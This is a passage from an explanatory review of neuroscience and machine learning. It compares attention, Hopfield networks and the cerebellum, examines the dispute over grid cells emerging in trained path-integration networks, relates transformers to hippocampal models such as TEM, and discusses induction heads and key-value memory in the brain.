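
- The model needs few granule cells to be active at once. In 2017 Laura Knogler and colleagues reported dense granule-cell activity in young zebrafish, and Andrea Giovannucci and colleagues reported widespread activity in mice that were learning to blink at a signal. Both groups measured calcium, which changes slowly, so cells that fired at slightly different times may have seemed active together.
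- The standard model places its locations at random. In 2023 Tri Nguyen, Logan Thomas and colleagues traced the wiring in a piece of mouse cerebellum and found that it was less random than the classic theories assume.
- In Kanerva's model, climbing fibres carry the word itself. In Albus's they carry corrections, which is closer to the common view that they signal errors. Dimitar Kostadinov and colleagues reported in 2019 that climbing fibres in mice also carry signals about reward.
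- Purkinje cells can learn the time between two events, and the model has no way to store it. It also doesn't explain how signals from mossy and climbing fibres arrive at the right times to change a synapse.

The whole link between attention and the cerebellum is also theoretical. Neither Kanerva nor Bricken and Pehlevan recorded from a cerebellum. The argument combines a mathematical approximation with a comparison of wiring diagrams, and both involve simplifications. A direct test would measure how many granule cells respond to both of two inputs, and whether that number falls exponentially as the inputs become less alike.

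### A network that forgets less

Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, used Kanerva's model to make a network forget less when it learns new tasks. They changed a feed-forward network, the kind of layer that alternates with attention in a transformer, to work more like the model. In the changed network, only the few most strongly activated units respond to each input, much as inhibitory cells may limit how many granule cells fire at once. Different inputs then tend to use different units, so learning a new task overwrites less of what the network learned before.

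The network learned a series of tasks well without revisiting earlier ones or being told which task it was doing. Bricken and colleagues found that this required every feature they had taken from biology. The result suggests that a cerebellum-like design is useful to engineers, but it is no evidence that attention works like the cerebellum, because the researchers deliberately copied the features from biology and the changes did not involve attention.

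## Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

Bricken and colleagues said which features they had copied from biology. In navigation research, it is harder to tell how much of the brain's solution the researchers have built into a network. In 2018 and 2019, three groups reported that networks trained to keep track of their own position had developed something like grid cells, one of the most distinctive cell types in the brain. A later study of more than 11,000 networks found that this result depended on the researchers' choices. The dispute that followed is the most serious challenge to the claim that networks find the brain's solutions unaided.

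### Grid cells and path integration

The medial entorhinal cortex lies next to the hippocampus and provides much of its input. In 2005 Torkel Hafting and colleagues reported that as a rat moves around, some cells in the medial entorhinal cortex fire at places that form a triangular lattice across the whole floor. Researchers usually call the lattice hexagonal, because each point has six nearest neighbours. Place cells, which are in the hippocampus, fire at one place or at a few irregularly spaced ones.

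Grid cells come in groups called modules. Cells in the same module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, but each lattice is shifted relative to the others. A rat has a handful of modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one to the next.

Most researchers think that grid cells help with path integration, tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. A person does this when crossing a familiar room in the dark. Modules make path integration easier. Suppose a corridor has 60 positions. With one place cell for each position, the brain needs 60 cells. Three modules whose cells repeat every 3, 4 and 5 positions need only 12, because each of the 60 positions activates a different combination. When the animal takes a step, the activity in every module moves to the next cell, wherever the animal is in the corridor.

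Cells that fire at several irregular places could also encode many positions. But Dorrell and Whittington explain in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) that the brain would then have to learn how each movement changes each combination of active cells.

In 2018 Mariana Gil and colleagues removed a type of receptor from the region around the entorhinal cortex in mice. This disrupted grid cells but not other spatial cells, and the mice got worse at path integration. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* objected that such results could have other explanations, and Dorrell and Whittington agreed that they had overstated the experimental evidence.

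Researchers had already built path integrators with grid cells by hand, including the one in Yoram Burak and Ila Fiete's *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells* (2009). In these models, carefully chosen connections make regularly spaced bumps of activity form across a sheet of cells, and signals about the animal's velocity move the bumps. By training networks instead, researchers could test whether the same pattern would appear without anyone wiring it in.

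### Networks that seemed to find grid cells

The usual experiment trains a recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back into itself at every step:

g(t + 1) = f(W g(t) + M v(t) + b)

Here g is the network's activity, v is the velocity it receives, W and M are learned weights, b is a set of constant offsets, and f is a simple function. The network starts from a known position, then receives only velocities, and must output its current position. After training, the researchers simulate a long walk and map where each unit is active. They give each map a grid score by comparing it with rotated copies of itself, since a hexagonal lattice looks the same after a 60° turn but not a 30° turn.

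Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a network to report its x and y coordinates. Some units developed lattices, though often square ones, and others responded to borders or in parallel bands. The same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a larger system that also learned to navigate to goals. It had to report the activity of simulated place cells, each with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) field. Units in one layer became somewhat grid-like when the researchers randomly switched off half of that layer during training.

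The number of grid-like units found in such networks depends heavily on the test used. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, concluded that the hexagonal patterns in Banino's network were no better than those in smoothed random noise. When they changed the simulated place cells and kept the units' activity from falling below zero, their own network developed much clearer hexagonal lattices. Their mathematical theory of why the lattices formed linked trained networks to the hand-built ones.

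### The study of 11,000 networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how often networks trained on path integration develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated box 2.2 metres square, varying the architecture, the function f, the training method and how the network had to report its position. They concentrated on settings close to those that had already worked, which should have favoured grid cells. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold.

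Most of the networks could locate themselves to within 10 centimetres, but few had even one grid-like unit. Grid cells did not develop in networks that reported coordinates, or in networks that reported the activity of place cells with Gaussian fields. Lattices appeared only when the target for each simulated place cell was a narrow bump minus a wider one, called a difference of Gaussians:

p(d) = A exp(−d²/2σ²) − B exp(−d²/2τ²)

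Here d is the distance from the centre of the cell's field, σ and τ are the widths of the two bumps, and A and B are their heights. The target is positive near the centre and negative in a surrounding ring that real place cells do not have.

Any such target can be described as a sum of striped patterns with different spacings. A single Gaussian bump consists mainly of uniform activity and very wide stripes. Subtracting a wider bump with the same total removes the uniform part and weakens the widest stripes, which leaves a preferred spacing in between. With widths of 0.12 and 0.24 metres, the strengths are:

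| Spacing of the stripes | Gaussian target | Difference of Gaussians |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (no stripes) | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2.2 m | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 1.1 m | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 0.78 m | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 0.55 m | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 0.40 m | 0.17 | 0.17 |

A network that has to reproduce the second kind of target does best if its units' activity repeats at the preferred spacing, here about 0.78 metres. Activity that repeats in one direction forms stripes, and adding several sets of stripes together gives a lattice. A hexagonal lattice suits units whose activity can't be negative, because three sets of stripes at 60° to each other add up to 3 at the peaks but only −1.5 at the lowest points. Adding a constant of 1.5 therefore keeps the total from going negative. A square lattice, made from two sets at right angles, ranges from 2 to −2 and needs a constant of 2.

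So the repeating pattern comes from the targets. Schaeffer and colleagues found that wider targets produced wider lattices, so the networks can't be used to predict the brain's grid spacing. Almost every network also developed only one grid module, whereas animals have several.

Small details of the target mattered too. Sorscher's group had described bumps of equal height, but their code gave the two bumps equal totals. When Schaeffer and colleagues used equal heights, no lattices formed, because a bump twice as wide and equally high has four times the total, which again makes uniform activity the strongest part of the target. Schaeffer's group then trained 1,086 networks with other heights for which the theory allows lattices. Only one scored higher than the networks with equal totals, and two copies of it that differed only in their random starting weights scored poorly.

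Real place cells have fields of different sizes, and many have several fields. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells this variety, the networks estimated their position equally well but no longer developed grid cells.

In 2021 Aran Nayebi and colleagues reported that networks trained on the idealised targets predicted recordings from a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this has little to do with grid cells. Across five architectures, the networks with the most varied activity predicted the recordings best, perhaps because they gave the linear map used for the predictions more distinct signals to combine. They call this evidence preliminary, but it is another reason not to infer a shared mechanism from how well a network predicts brain recordings.

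### The reply from Sorscher and colleagues

In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) denied that the emergence of grid cells was fragile. Their theory had already set out the conditions for it, including activity that can't be negative and targets with a preferred spacing. They argued that hexagonal grid cells "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should" and fail to emerge otherwise. If so, the absence of grid cells in networks with coordinate or Gaussian targets supports the theory, and the success rate across 11,000 networks mostly reflects how many had settings the theory had already ruled out.

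In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), Sorscher and colleagues also reported that their trained networks fitted neural responses significantly better than hand-designed models did. The networks could therefore be useful to neuroscientists even if grid cells appear only under narrow conditions.

The reply answers the complaint about low success rates well, but it fits poorly with the 1,086 networks that mostly failed within the range the theory allows. It also doesn't support the broader claim that training a network to path integrate is enough to produce grid cells. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) say this was the claim they had challenged, and that grid-like tuning almost never appears unless researchers insert it by means unrelated to path integration.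 The two sides' results largely agree on this point, since Sorscher's theory also predicts no grid cells for most targets.

Researchers still disagree about whether the brain meets the theory's conditions. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) compared two of the theory's critical assumptions with recordings of real place cells and found that neither was likely to be true. Dorrell and Whittington don't think the need for particular settings rules the theory out, because the brain could use those settings, but they see no evidence that it uses place cells with a negative ring as targets.

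Path integration gives the cells in these models a shared orientation, though the targets alone can produce the hexagons. Researchers can get hexagonal lattices without path integration by finding the best non-negative summary of the simulated place cells used as targets. Those lattices fall into two groups, rotated by 30° relative to each other, which isn't seen in real modules. Dorrell and Whittington report that adding path integration aligns the lattices.

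### Objectives that produce several modules

Later networks did without simulated place cells. In a second 2023 paper, on self-supervised learning, Rylan Schaeffer, Ila Fiete and others trained a network whose weights depend on the movement it makes:

g(x + Δx) = f(W(Δx) g(x) + b)

Here g(x) is the activity at position x, and W(Δx) is the set of weights for a step of Δx. The objective penalises any two positions x and x′ whose activity is too similar, by an amount that depends on

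exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² / 2σ²)

Other parts of the objective limit the network's capacity and make short steps of equal length in space produce equally large changes in activity. Activity can't be negative, and its overall size is fixed. Under these conditions, the network developed several modules, and the lattices within each module lined up.

The exponential penalty seems to be essential. It is 1 when two positions have identical activity, 0.61 when they are σ apart, and only 0.01 when they are 3σ apart. Once two positions are easy to tell apart, the network gains almost nothing by separating them further, so it works on the pairs it still confuses. A linear measure of similarity keeps rewarding the network for separating pairs that are already distinct. Dorrell and Whittington searched for the best code under each kind of objective when neurons are scarce:

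| Objective | Position only | Position and path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several irregular fields | Several modules of grid cells |

When there were more neurons than positions, simple place cells were best in all four cases. Grid cells are the best code found so far for an animal that has few neurons and also needs to update its position as it moves, but they are not the most efficient code for position in general.

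This explanation needs no unrealistic place cells, and its ingredients are plausible for many parts of the brain. Whittington and Dorrell cite grid cells to support their view that a few biological constraints can be enough, even for the tuning of single cells. But the people who chose these ingredients also knew what grid cells look like. Dorrell and Whittington write that they introduced the nonlinear objective because linear ones had failed to produce several modules. They know of only two models in which several modules emerge as the best solution, and both use that objective.

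The trained networks also seem to track position by a different mechanism from the brain's. Some entorhinal cells fire in a grid pattern only when the animal is facing a particular direction. In hand-built models, these cells shift activity from one grid cell to the next, and recent measurements of connections in the brain fit this arrangement. The networks with movement-dependent weights have no equivalent of these cells. Vemund Schøyen and colleagues trained ordinary recurrent networks in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells* (2023) and found that units with band-like firing did the path integration, which still worked without the grid cells. In 2025, Tianhao Chu and colleagues proposed that such networks split movement across a floor into two one-dimensional problems, and that the training objective then turns the bands into a grid.

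Fitting grid cells into the larger circuit is also difficult. Recurrent networks that learn to reconstruct what an animal senses can develop place cells. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) reports that simply connecting such a network to a path integrator in both directions does not produce both grid and place cells, perhaps because the two cell types need different recurrent dynamics. The paper proposes a model that does produce both and qualitatively reproduces several experimental findings, such as how the cells respond when someone removes a wall, and the appearance of place cells before grid cells in young animals.

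### When researchers know the answer

Researchers who are looking for grid cells can try different targets, functions and penalties until grid cells appear, and then publish the version that worked. Those choices bring information about the brain into the network, even though nobody copied the connections of a rat's brain into it. A network that develops grid cells after such a search is therefore not an independent discovery of the brain's solution, even if training set all its weights. Schaeffer and colleagues think it highly improbable that trained networks would have led anyone to predict grid cells if experimenters hadn't already found them.

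One *eLife* reviewer noted that researchers can use such models to test what grid cells are for if they know the biological constraints, or to look for the constraints if they know what grid cells are for. If they try to do both at once, they can adjust the constraints until the expected function produces the expected cells. Dorrell and Whittington replied that nearly all theories have adjustable parameters, and that they "never found this as damning" as Schaeffer and colleagues did. A theory that works only for certain values may still be the right theory of the brain. This is a reasonable defence of the models as neuroscience, but it doesn't support the argument that engineers will arrive at the brain's solutions without knowing them.

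The difference matters for newer claims too. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) describes hexagonal firing as a "convergent solution" that formed spontaneously in a network trained to predict its next sensory input. The network's designers say they took inspiration from the brain's navigation system and built the network to test whether grid cells would emerge. The result may well be robust, but checking that requires varying the design and reporting how often grid cells appear, as Schaeffer and colleagues did.

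The edge detectors in AlexNet are better evidence of convergence than grid cells in trained networks, because AlexNet's designers were trying to classify photographs and had no reason to keep adjusting the network until edge detectors appeared. Predictions made before the measurements are also stronger evidence. Before anyone had discovered grid cells, Alexei Samsonovich and Bruce McNaughton proposed that the brain might represent space with a repeating code, though their model implied square lattices. Theorists had built that model by hand to explain how animals navigate. No trained network has produced a comparable prediction about grid cells, although the newer theories make claims that experiments can check, for example about the angles between modules.

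## Transformers, place cells and grid cells

Whittington, Warren and Behrens reported in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (2022) that grid cells and place cells also appeared in a modified transformer. They started from a model of the hippocampus and showed that its memory works much like attention. This connects attention to cells that neuroscientists have recorded for decades. How far the result applies to ordinary transformers depends on which parts of the system produced the cells.

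### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

The hippocampus tracks position and also helps us remember how things are related, such as who is whose aunt. *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (Whittington, Muller and colleagues, 2020) treated both as the same problem of applying a familiar structure to unfamiliar things. The name refers to Edward Tolman, who argued that animals organise their knowledge in a "cognitive map", and Howard Eichenbaum, who studied memory for relations.

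The model (TEM for short) moves around a map that it can't see. At each step it receives an observation and an action, such as "go north" or "go from parent to child", and has to predict the next observation. It has three main parts:

- The structural code g represents the current position. Each action a changes it through its own learned weights: g(t + 1) = f(g(t)Wₐ).
- The sensory input x represents what is at that position.
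- A fast memory M binds the two together.

In the brain, g would correspond to activity in the medial entorhinal cortex, x to activity in the neighbouring lateral entorhinal cortex, and their combination to activity in the hippocampus.

Suppose TEM walks through four rooms that form a square:

| Step | Movement | Position code | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | (0, 0) | Kitchen |
| 2 | North | (0, 1) | Study |
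| 3 | East | (1, 1) | Library |
| 4 | South | (1, 0) | Hall |

If the next movement is west, TEM predicts the kitchen, even though it has never taken that link. Its weights for "west" change the code from (1, 0) to (0, 0), and its memory holds "kitchen" for (0, 0). (The real codes are longer lists of numbers that TEM has to learn.) TEM handles family trees the same way. After learning that Bob is Cat's brother and that Cat is Fran's mother, it identified Fran as Bob's niece, because "sister" followed by "daughter" changes the code in the same way as "niece".

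This means a learner needs much less experience. In one of the paper's examples, a learner that knows the structure can infer all 42 links on a map after visiting every position, which can be done in 18 steps.

TEM learns at two speeds. Backpropagation slowly adjusts the weights Wₐ over many environments with the same structure but different observations. The memory M changes at every step as connections strengthen between units that are active together. Each memory unit multiplies one unit of g by one unit of x, so 4 position units and 3 sensory units give 12 memory units. TEM can then use a position to retrieve what was there. It can also use an observation to retrieve the position where it last made that observation, which helps correct the errors that build up in path integration.

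### Cells in the model and in animals

After training on flat maps, some units in g resembled grid cells, and others resembled band cells, which fire in parallel stripes. Both kinds kept their patterns when the observations changed. The memory units resembled place cells, and in a new environment they became active in different places, as place cells do when they remap. When the simulated animal preferred to stay near walls or approach objects, g also developed cells that responded to borders, or to any object at a particular distance and direction. All these cell types exist in rodents.

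TEM's developers knew which cells they hoped to find, as did researchers who trained other networks to navigate. They based its architecture on the anatomy of the hippocampal region and divided g into parallel streams, which may help explain why the model developed grids with several spacings. Some of their maps gave each position six neighbours, which may also have encouraged hexagonal patterns.

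TEM's prediction about remapping is better evidence. In TEM, a memory unit needs input from g, so between environments it should move to a place where the same grid cells are active, whereas neuroscientists commonly believed that place cells move at random. Whittington and colleagues checked this with existing recordings from rats and mice. For each pair of a place cell and a grid cell, they measured how active the grid cell was where the place cell fired most, then correlated this activity between two environments. The correlation was 0.32 for 115 pairs in rats and 0.27 for 64 pairs in mice, compared with 0.31 in the model. Both animal correlations were higher than chance, though a second measure gave a significant result only in the rats. The result doesn't single out TEM, because other models in which grid cells drive place cells might predict something similar.

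TEM also reproduced the results of an experiment in which mice ran around a track and got a reward every four laps. Some cells in the mouse hippocampus had fired mainly on one of the four laps, and TEM's memory units did the same. TEM's structural code also developed units whose activity repeated every four laps. This was a new prediction about the entorhinal cortex, which the experimenters had not recorded from.

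*Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (2025) extends the idea of combined cells by treating hippocampal activity as a combination of reusable building blocks, such as codes for position and for the direction of an object. The researchers predicted that replay, in which hippocampal cells repeat earlier activity, builds these combinations. In two data sets, after an animal discovered a landmark, replay created and strengthened new firing fields elsewhere. When the landmark moved, a new field formed at the same distance and direction from its new position.

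### From memory retrieval to attention

TEM stores its memories as a Hopfield network does. If pτ is the memory from step τ, the connections are

M = Σ pτᵀpτ

One step of retrieval then weights each memory by its similarity to the query q:

qM = Σ (q · pτ) pτ

Each memory is a product of a position and an observation, which makes the comparison simpler. If the query contains only the current position gₜ, its similarity to a memory is gₜ · gτ multiplied by the sum of the entries in xτ. Whittington, Warren and Behrens argue that training should keep such sums about equal, since otherwise TEM would favour some memories over others. Keeping only the sensory part of the result leaves

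retrieved x ≈ constant × Σ (gₜ · gτ) xτ

Attention on the same ingredients would be

retrieved x = softmax(gₜGᵀ/√d) X

where the rows of G are the earlier position codes and the rows of X are the observations made there. The current position is the query, the earlier positions are the keys, and the observations are the values.

The remaining difference is softmax. Suppose the current position code has a similarity of 1 to the kitchen's code, 0.5 to the study's and the hall's, and 0 to the library's. Without softmax, the kitchen makes up half of the result. If training scales the similarities up by a factor of 10, softmax gives the kitchen a weight of 0.99. The original TEM gets a clean memory by repeating its retrieval step with a nonlinear function in between. The derivation leaves out both the repetition and the nonlinear function, so it applies to a simplified version of TEM's memory.

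The match between transformers and TEM is related to the one between attention and Hopfield networks, because TEM's memory is a kind of Hopfield network. The match with TEM also suggests a possible role for queries, keys and values in a part of the brain where researchers can look for them.

### Position encodings that follow movement

Attention alone ignores the order of its inputs. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so without further information each word would get the same output in both. Transformers therefore need position encodings, lists of numbers that identify each place in the sequence. The usual encodings come from sine and cosine waves and are the same for every text.

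Whittington, Warren and Behrens made three changes to turn a transformer into a version of TEM, which they call TEM-t:

- The queries and keys come only from the position encodings, through the same weights, and the values come only from the observations.
- Each step can attend only to earlier steps, as in many language models.
- The position encodings are recurrent, meaning that the network calculates each one from the one before and the latest action: e(t + 1) = f(e(t)Wₐ).

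In the four-room example, an ordinary transformer would give the fifth step its own encoding, even though the walker is back in the kitchen. TEM-t can learn to give the fifth step the same encoding as the first, so the query matches the first key and retrieves "kitchen".

The learned encodings resembled grid cells and band cells. The researchers looked for place cells among the memory neurons in Krotov and Hopfield's version of attention. Softmax keeps most of these neurons nearly silent, so each one was active around a single place. But these neurons remapped at random, unlike the real place cells in the 2020 analysis. The researchers suggest that the hippocampus may also contain cells that get their position directly from grid cells, and that a mixture of the two kinds would produce the partial correlation seen in animals.

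TEM-t learned from far fewer examples than TEM and took less time per training step. The researchers stopped training it after 20,000 updates, whereas TEM can need up to 50,000. They don't claim the comparison is fair, because they had not optimised TEM's code for speed. They also report that TEM-t can store many more memories, but the paper doesn't show those results.

Quanta Magazine (2022) described the hippocampus as basically a transformer "in disguise". The underlying paper makes a narrower claim. It relates transformers to models of the hippocampus and explicitly does not infer a close relationship with the brain from the similar cells.

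A standard transformer's position encoding does not learn to follow movement. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) say in *Key-value memory in the brain* that the usual fixed encodings would not have produced the model's spatial cells. The grid-like cells developed in the model's recurrent part, which works like the networks other researchers had trained to navigate. The spatial cells came from the modified system, so only the attention step converged with the hippocampal model independently.

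### Induction heads and human recall

Language models that nobody modified to resemble the hippocampus offer a fairer test. In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) compared some of these models' attention heads with people's memory for lists of words. They focused on induction heads, which help with in-context learning, the ability to use information in a prompt without changing the weights. If a text contains "light, cat, table, water" and then "cat" again, an induction head attends to "table", the word after the first "cat", and makes it a more likely prediction.

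In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. After one word, they tend to recall another that was close to it in the list, and more often a later word than an earlier one. The contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model explains this with a mental context that changes slowly:

tᵢ = ρtᵢ₋₁ + βcᵢ

Here tᵢ is the context after word i, cᵢ is what the word adds to it, β sets how quickly the context changes, and ρ keeps its overall size constant. The model stores each word with the context just before it. Suppose β is 0.6, ρ is 0.8 and each word adds only itself. The context for "table" then contains "cat" at a strength of 0.6, the context for "water" contains it at 0.48, and the context for "light" doesn't contain it. Recalling "cat" is therefore a good cue for "table", a weaker one for "water" and no cue for "light". People sometimes go backwards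 and recall a word from earlier in the list, so in the model a recalled word also brings back some of its old context, which resembles the contexts of words on both sides.

Ji-An and colleagues showed that CMR amounts to two steps of attention without softmax. The first step uses the current word as a query to find the context in which that word appeared before. The second step uses that context as a query to find the word that came next. Some induction heads in small transformers work in a similar way but use position encodings instead of the changing context.

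The researchers then gave random sequences of words, each repeated once, to 12 language models, including GPT-2 and versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They fitted CMR to each head's average attention at different distances from the matching word. For the strongest induction heads, CMR's average error was between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with about 1 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of adjustable settings. The fitted values of β were in a similar range to those for people. In most of the models tested, removing the 10% of heads that best fitted CMR harmed in-context learning on ordinary text more than removing the same number of heads at random.

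Doing better than a bell curve is a modest achievement, and a system that has to predict the next word can be expected to prefer later words. The spread of attention to neighbouring words is more interesting, because people's recall spreads in much the same way. But CMR describes behaviour, so the match doesn't show that neurons carry out attention. Ji-An and colleagues also acknowledge that the heads may help in-context learning for reasons unrelated to their resemblance to CMR.

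Still, these models learned from ordinary text, and nobody tuned them to recall words as people do. The result is therefore better evidence of convergence than the grid cells in TEM-t, even though it involves no brain recordings.

### Separate keys and values in the brain

Many models of memory use the same representation to store a memory and to find it. A book separates the two, since its index helps a reader find a page but doesn't contain what the page explains. Gershman and colleagues propose that the brain also separates them. In their proposal, the hippocampus holds the keys, which are used to find memories, and the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, holds the values, which are the memories' contents. Teyler and DiScenna had already suggested in the 1980s that the hippocampus works as an index to patterns in the cortex.

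The first line of evidence is that people seem to lose access to memories more than the memories themselves. In an experiment by Berens and colleagues, people learned where words had appeared. They later recalled fewer locations, but were just as precise about the ones they recalled. Memories lost through amnesia also sometimes return.

Evidence also suggests that the hippocampus directs the search for memories stored elsewhere. Winocur and colleagues gave rats a shock in one setting. A day later the rats froze only in that setting, but after a week they also froze in a different one. Briefly returning them to the original setting restored the distinction, except in rats with hippocampal damage. Human brain recordings also fit this idea. When people learn two overlapping routes, their hippocampal activity for the shared section becomes less alike between the routes, which would help keep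 two keys distinct.

The third line of evidence is that people often know that they know something before they can recall it. In one study, people took less time to judge whether they knew the answer to a trivia question than to give it. Gershman and colleagues think this judgement may only require matching a query to a key, not retrieving the value.

This argument relies on existing experiments, most of which have other possible explanations. A Hopfield network also confuses memories when it stores too many, although it has no separate keys. The feeling of knowing is more specific evidence, because a model that compares cues directly with stored content can't check for a memory without retrieving some of it. But people might be judging from a fragment of the answer, or from how familiar the question seems.

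The anatomical division may also be too simple. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (2026) reviews recordings of human neurons that respond to particular concepts, and argues against rigidly separating memory for events from general knowledge. If hippocampal cells represent particular people or things, the hippocampus may store some content as well as keys. But the review also concludes that the hippocampus quickly forms sparse, arbitrary links, which is roughly what keys would need.

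The models differ on where the keys are. In the original TEM, the combined memories in the hippocampus serve as both keys and values, while in TEM-t the keys are position codes like those of the entorhinal cortex. The separation of keys from values was not entirely an engineering discovery. Gershman and colleagues call key-value memories "loosely inspired by the brain" and trace them to an early model by Teuvo Kohonen that was later applied to human memory.

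### A hippocampal memory without attention

*Episodic and associative memory from spatial scaffolds in the hippocampus* (Chandra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different model, Vector-HaSH, in which grid cells form a fixed scaffold for memories. Each combination of grid-cell activity produces its own pattern in the hippocampus through fixed random connections. To store an experience, the network links one of these patterns to the sensory input. When a partial cue later activates a rough version of the pattern, the grid cells settle into the nearest valid combination. This corrects the pattern, which then brings back the experience.

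Ten grid modules with 100 states each give the scaffold 10²⁰ possible states, and the model needs only about 1,000 grid and hippocampal cells to make them all stable. But it can't store that many detailed memories. Recall is perfect only until the number of memories reaches the number of hippocampal cells. After that, doubling the number of memories halves the detail in each. This is still better than a Hopfield network, which loses even its old memories once it stores too many.

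Vector-HaSH corrects the cue through its grid cells, so it doesn't need softmax to compare the cue with every stored memory. Gershman and colleagues, who include the Vector-HaSH paper's senior author, still describe the model as a key-value memory with random, fixed keys. The brain could therefore separate keys from values without the kind of attention transformers use. Because Vector-HaSH has grid cells built in, it provides no evidence that learning produces them.

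The senior author, Ila Fiete, called it a "first-draft model" in MIT's *How one brain circuit encodes memories both places and events*. Researchers have already changed it to explain how grid cells gradually map a new space. *Slow synaptic plasticity from the hippocampus underlies gradual mapping and fragmentation* uses a different grid-cell network, changes how the hippocampus learns its connections to that network, and adds a second speed of learning.

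*A memory model of rodent spatial navigation* proposes, more radically, that grid cells don't represent space at all. As a simulated animal explores, storing and retrieving memories spreads the memories out in a roughly hexagonal arrangement. If this is right, a hexagonal pattern isn't enough to show path integration, even in an animal.

Some recent work uses TEM without testing it against new recordings. *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (2026), for example, uses TEM as its model of relational memory and compares the layout of its activity with sensory maps. Known facts about grid cells don't easily decide between TEM and Vector-HaSH, because in both models grid cells keep their relationships to each other when the environment changes. The task with a reward every four laps might distinguish them. TEM predicts that some entorhinal cells will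 learn to repeat their activity every four laps, whereas the states of Vector-HaSH's grid cells don't depend on the task.

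## Comparing the cases and explaining the resemblance

The eight cases differ in how much the inventors took from the brain, in what matches, and in how well the match has held up:

| Case | What the inventors took from the brain | What matches | Predicted or noticed | Compared with | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition and the visual cortex | Layers, local filters and pooling | Representation, plus the copied architecture | Edge detectors noticed after training | Recordings | Strong for edge detectors, but the fit to IT has stopped improving with accuracy |
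| Language models and the language areas | Little beyond artificial neurons | Representation, perhaps the objective | Noticed afterwards | Recordings | Partial match, shared objective unproven |
| TD learning and dopamine | Ideas from animal learning, but not the dopamine cells | Learning rule | Basic rule noticed afterwards, distributional version predicted | Recordings of single cells | Strong in the striatum, though a rival theory survives |
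| Backpropagation and the cortex | An interest in brains, but no known mechanism | Possibly the learning rule | Neither, as nobody has found a clear match | Mostly simulated circuits | Open |
| Attention and Hopfield networks | No particular mechanism | One operation in the architecture | Noticed afterwards | A model | Exact for simplified attention, untested in brains |
| Attention and the cerebellum | No particular mechanism | One operation in the architecture | Noticed afterwards | A model and anatomy | Approximate, with parts of the mapping in dispute |
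| Navigation networks and grid cells | Knowledge of grid cells and place cells | Representation | Sought on purpose | Known cell types and some recordings | Depends on the researchers' choices |
| Transformers and the hippocampus | A model of the hippocampus, for the modified transformer | One operation and some representations | Partly sought on purpose | A model and known cell types | Weak for ordinary transformers |

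Only three of the eight cases (vision, language and dopamine) rest mainly on recordings. The three attention cases mainly compare attention with models, and someone would still have to show that the brain works like those models. These cases also overlap, because the memory in the hippocampal model is a kind of Hopfield network. The table therefore contains fewer than eight independent pieces of evidence.

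The methods with better-supported matches to the brain, such as TD learning and convolutional networks, tend to be the ones whose inventors knew more about brains or animals. Attention in machine learning drew much less on neuroscience, and nobody has identified the same mechanism in brain recordings. Distributional reinforcement learning is the clearest case of an engineering method that led to a specific prediction about the brain, which recordings then supported.

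### Hard tasks leave few solutions

A network can tell a circle from a square on a grey background in many ways, for example by counting corners or measuring the outline. There are far fewer ways to name the objects in ordinary photographs. According to Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's contravariance principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are likely to be more similar. If evolution and engineers solved the same hard task, brains and networks should therefore resemble each other even if the engineers didn't copy the brain.

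The claim about numbers is true almost by definition, because if everything that can do task A can also do task B, then A can't have more solutions than B. The claim about similarity is less certain, because a small set can still contain very different solutions. For example, there are only two simple rules for avoiding head-on collisions, everyone keeping left or everyone keeping right, and they are opposites.

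Yamins and Nayebi tried to make the principle exact with a set of theorems in August 2026. They consider networks in which each layer's summed inputs z determine those of the next layer:

z(next) = Wφ(z) + b

Here φ is either ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's z into the other's for every input. Brain scores test for this kind of match. Strong alignment is stricter because each unit in one network must match its own unit in the other, apart from a change of scale.

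To see how the two are related, suppose that two units in network A receive z₁ and z₂, while two units in network B receive z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. The networks are weakly aligned, since a linear map can turn either pair into the other. Then each network applies ReLU:

| A's units before ReLU | A's units after ReLU | B's units before ReLU | B's units after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
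| (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |

After ReLU, two inputs produce the same activity in network A but different activity in network B, so no map can recover B's activity from A's. If later layers use this difference, the networks can't be weakly aligned at the next layer. Networks that are weakly aligned at both layers must therefore have matching units.

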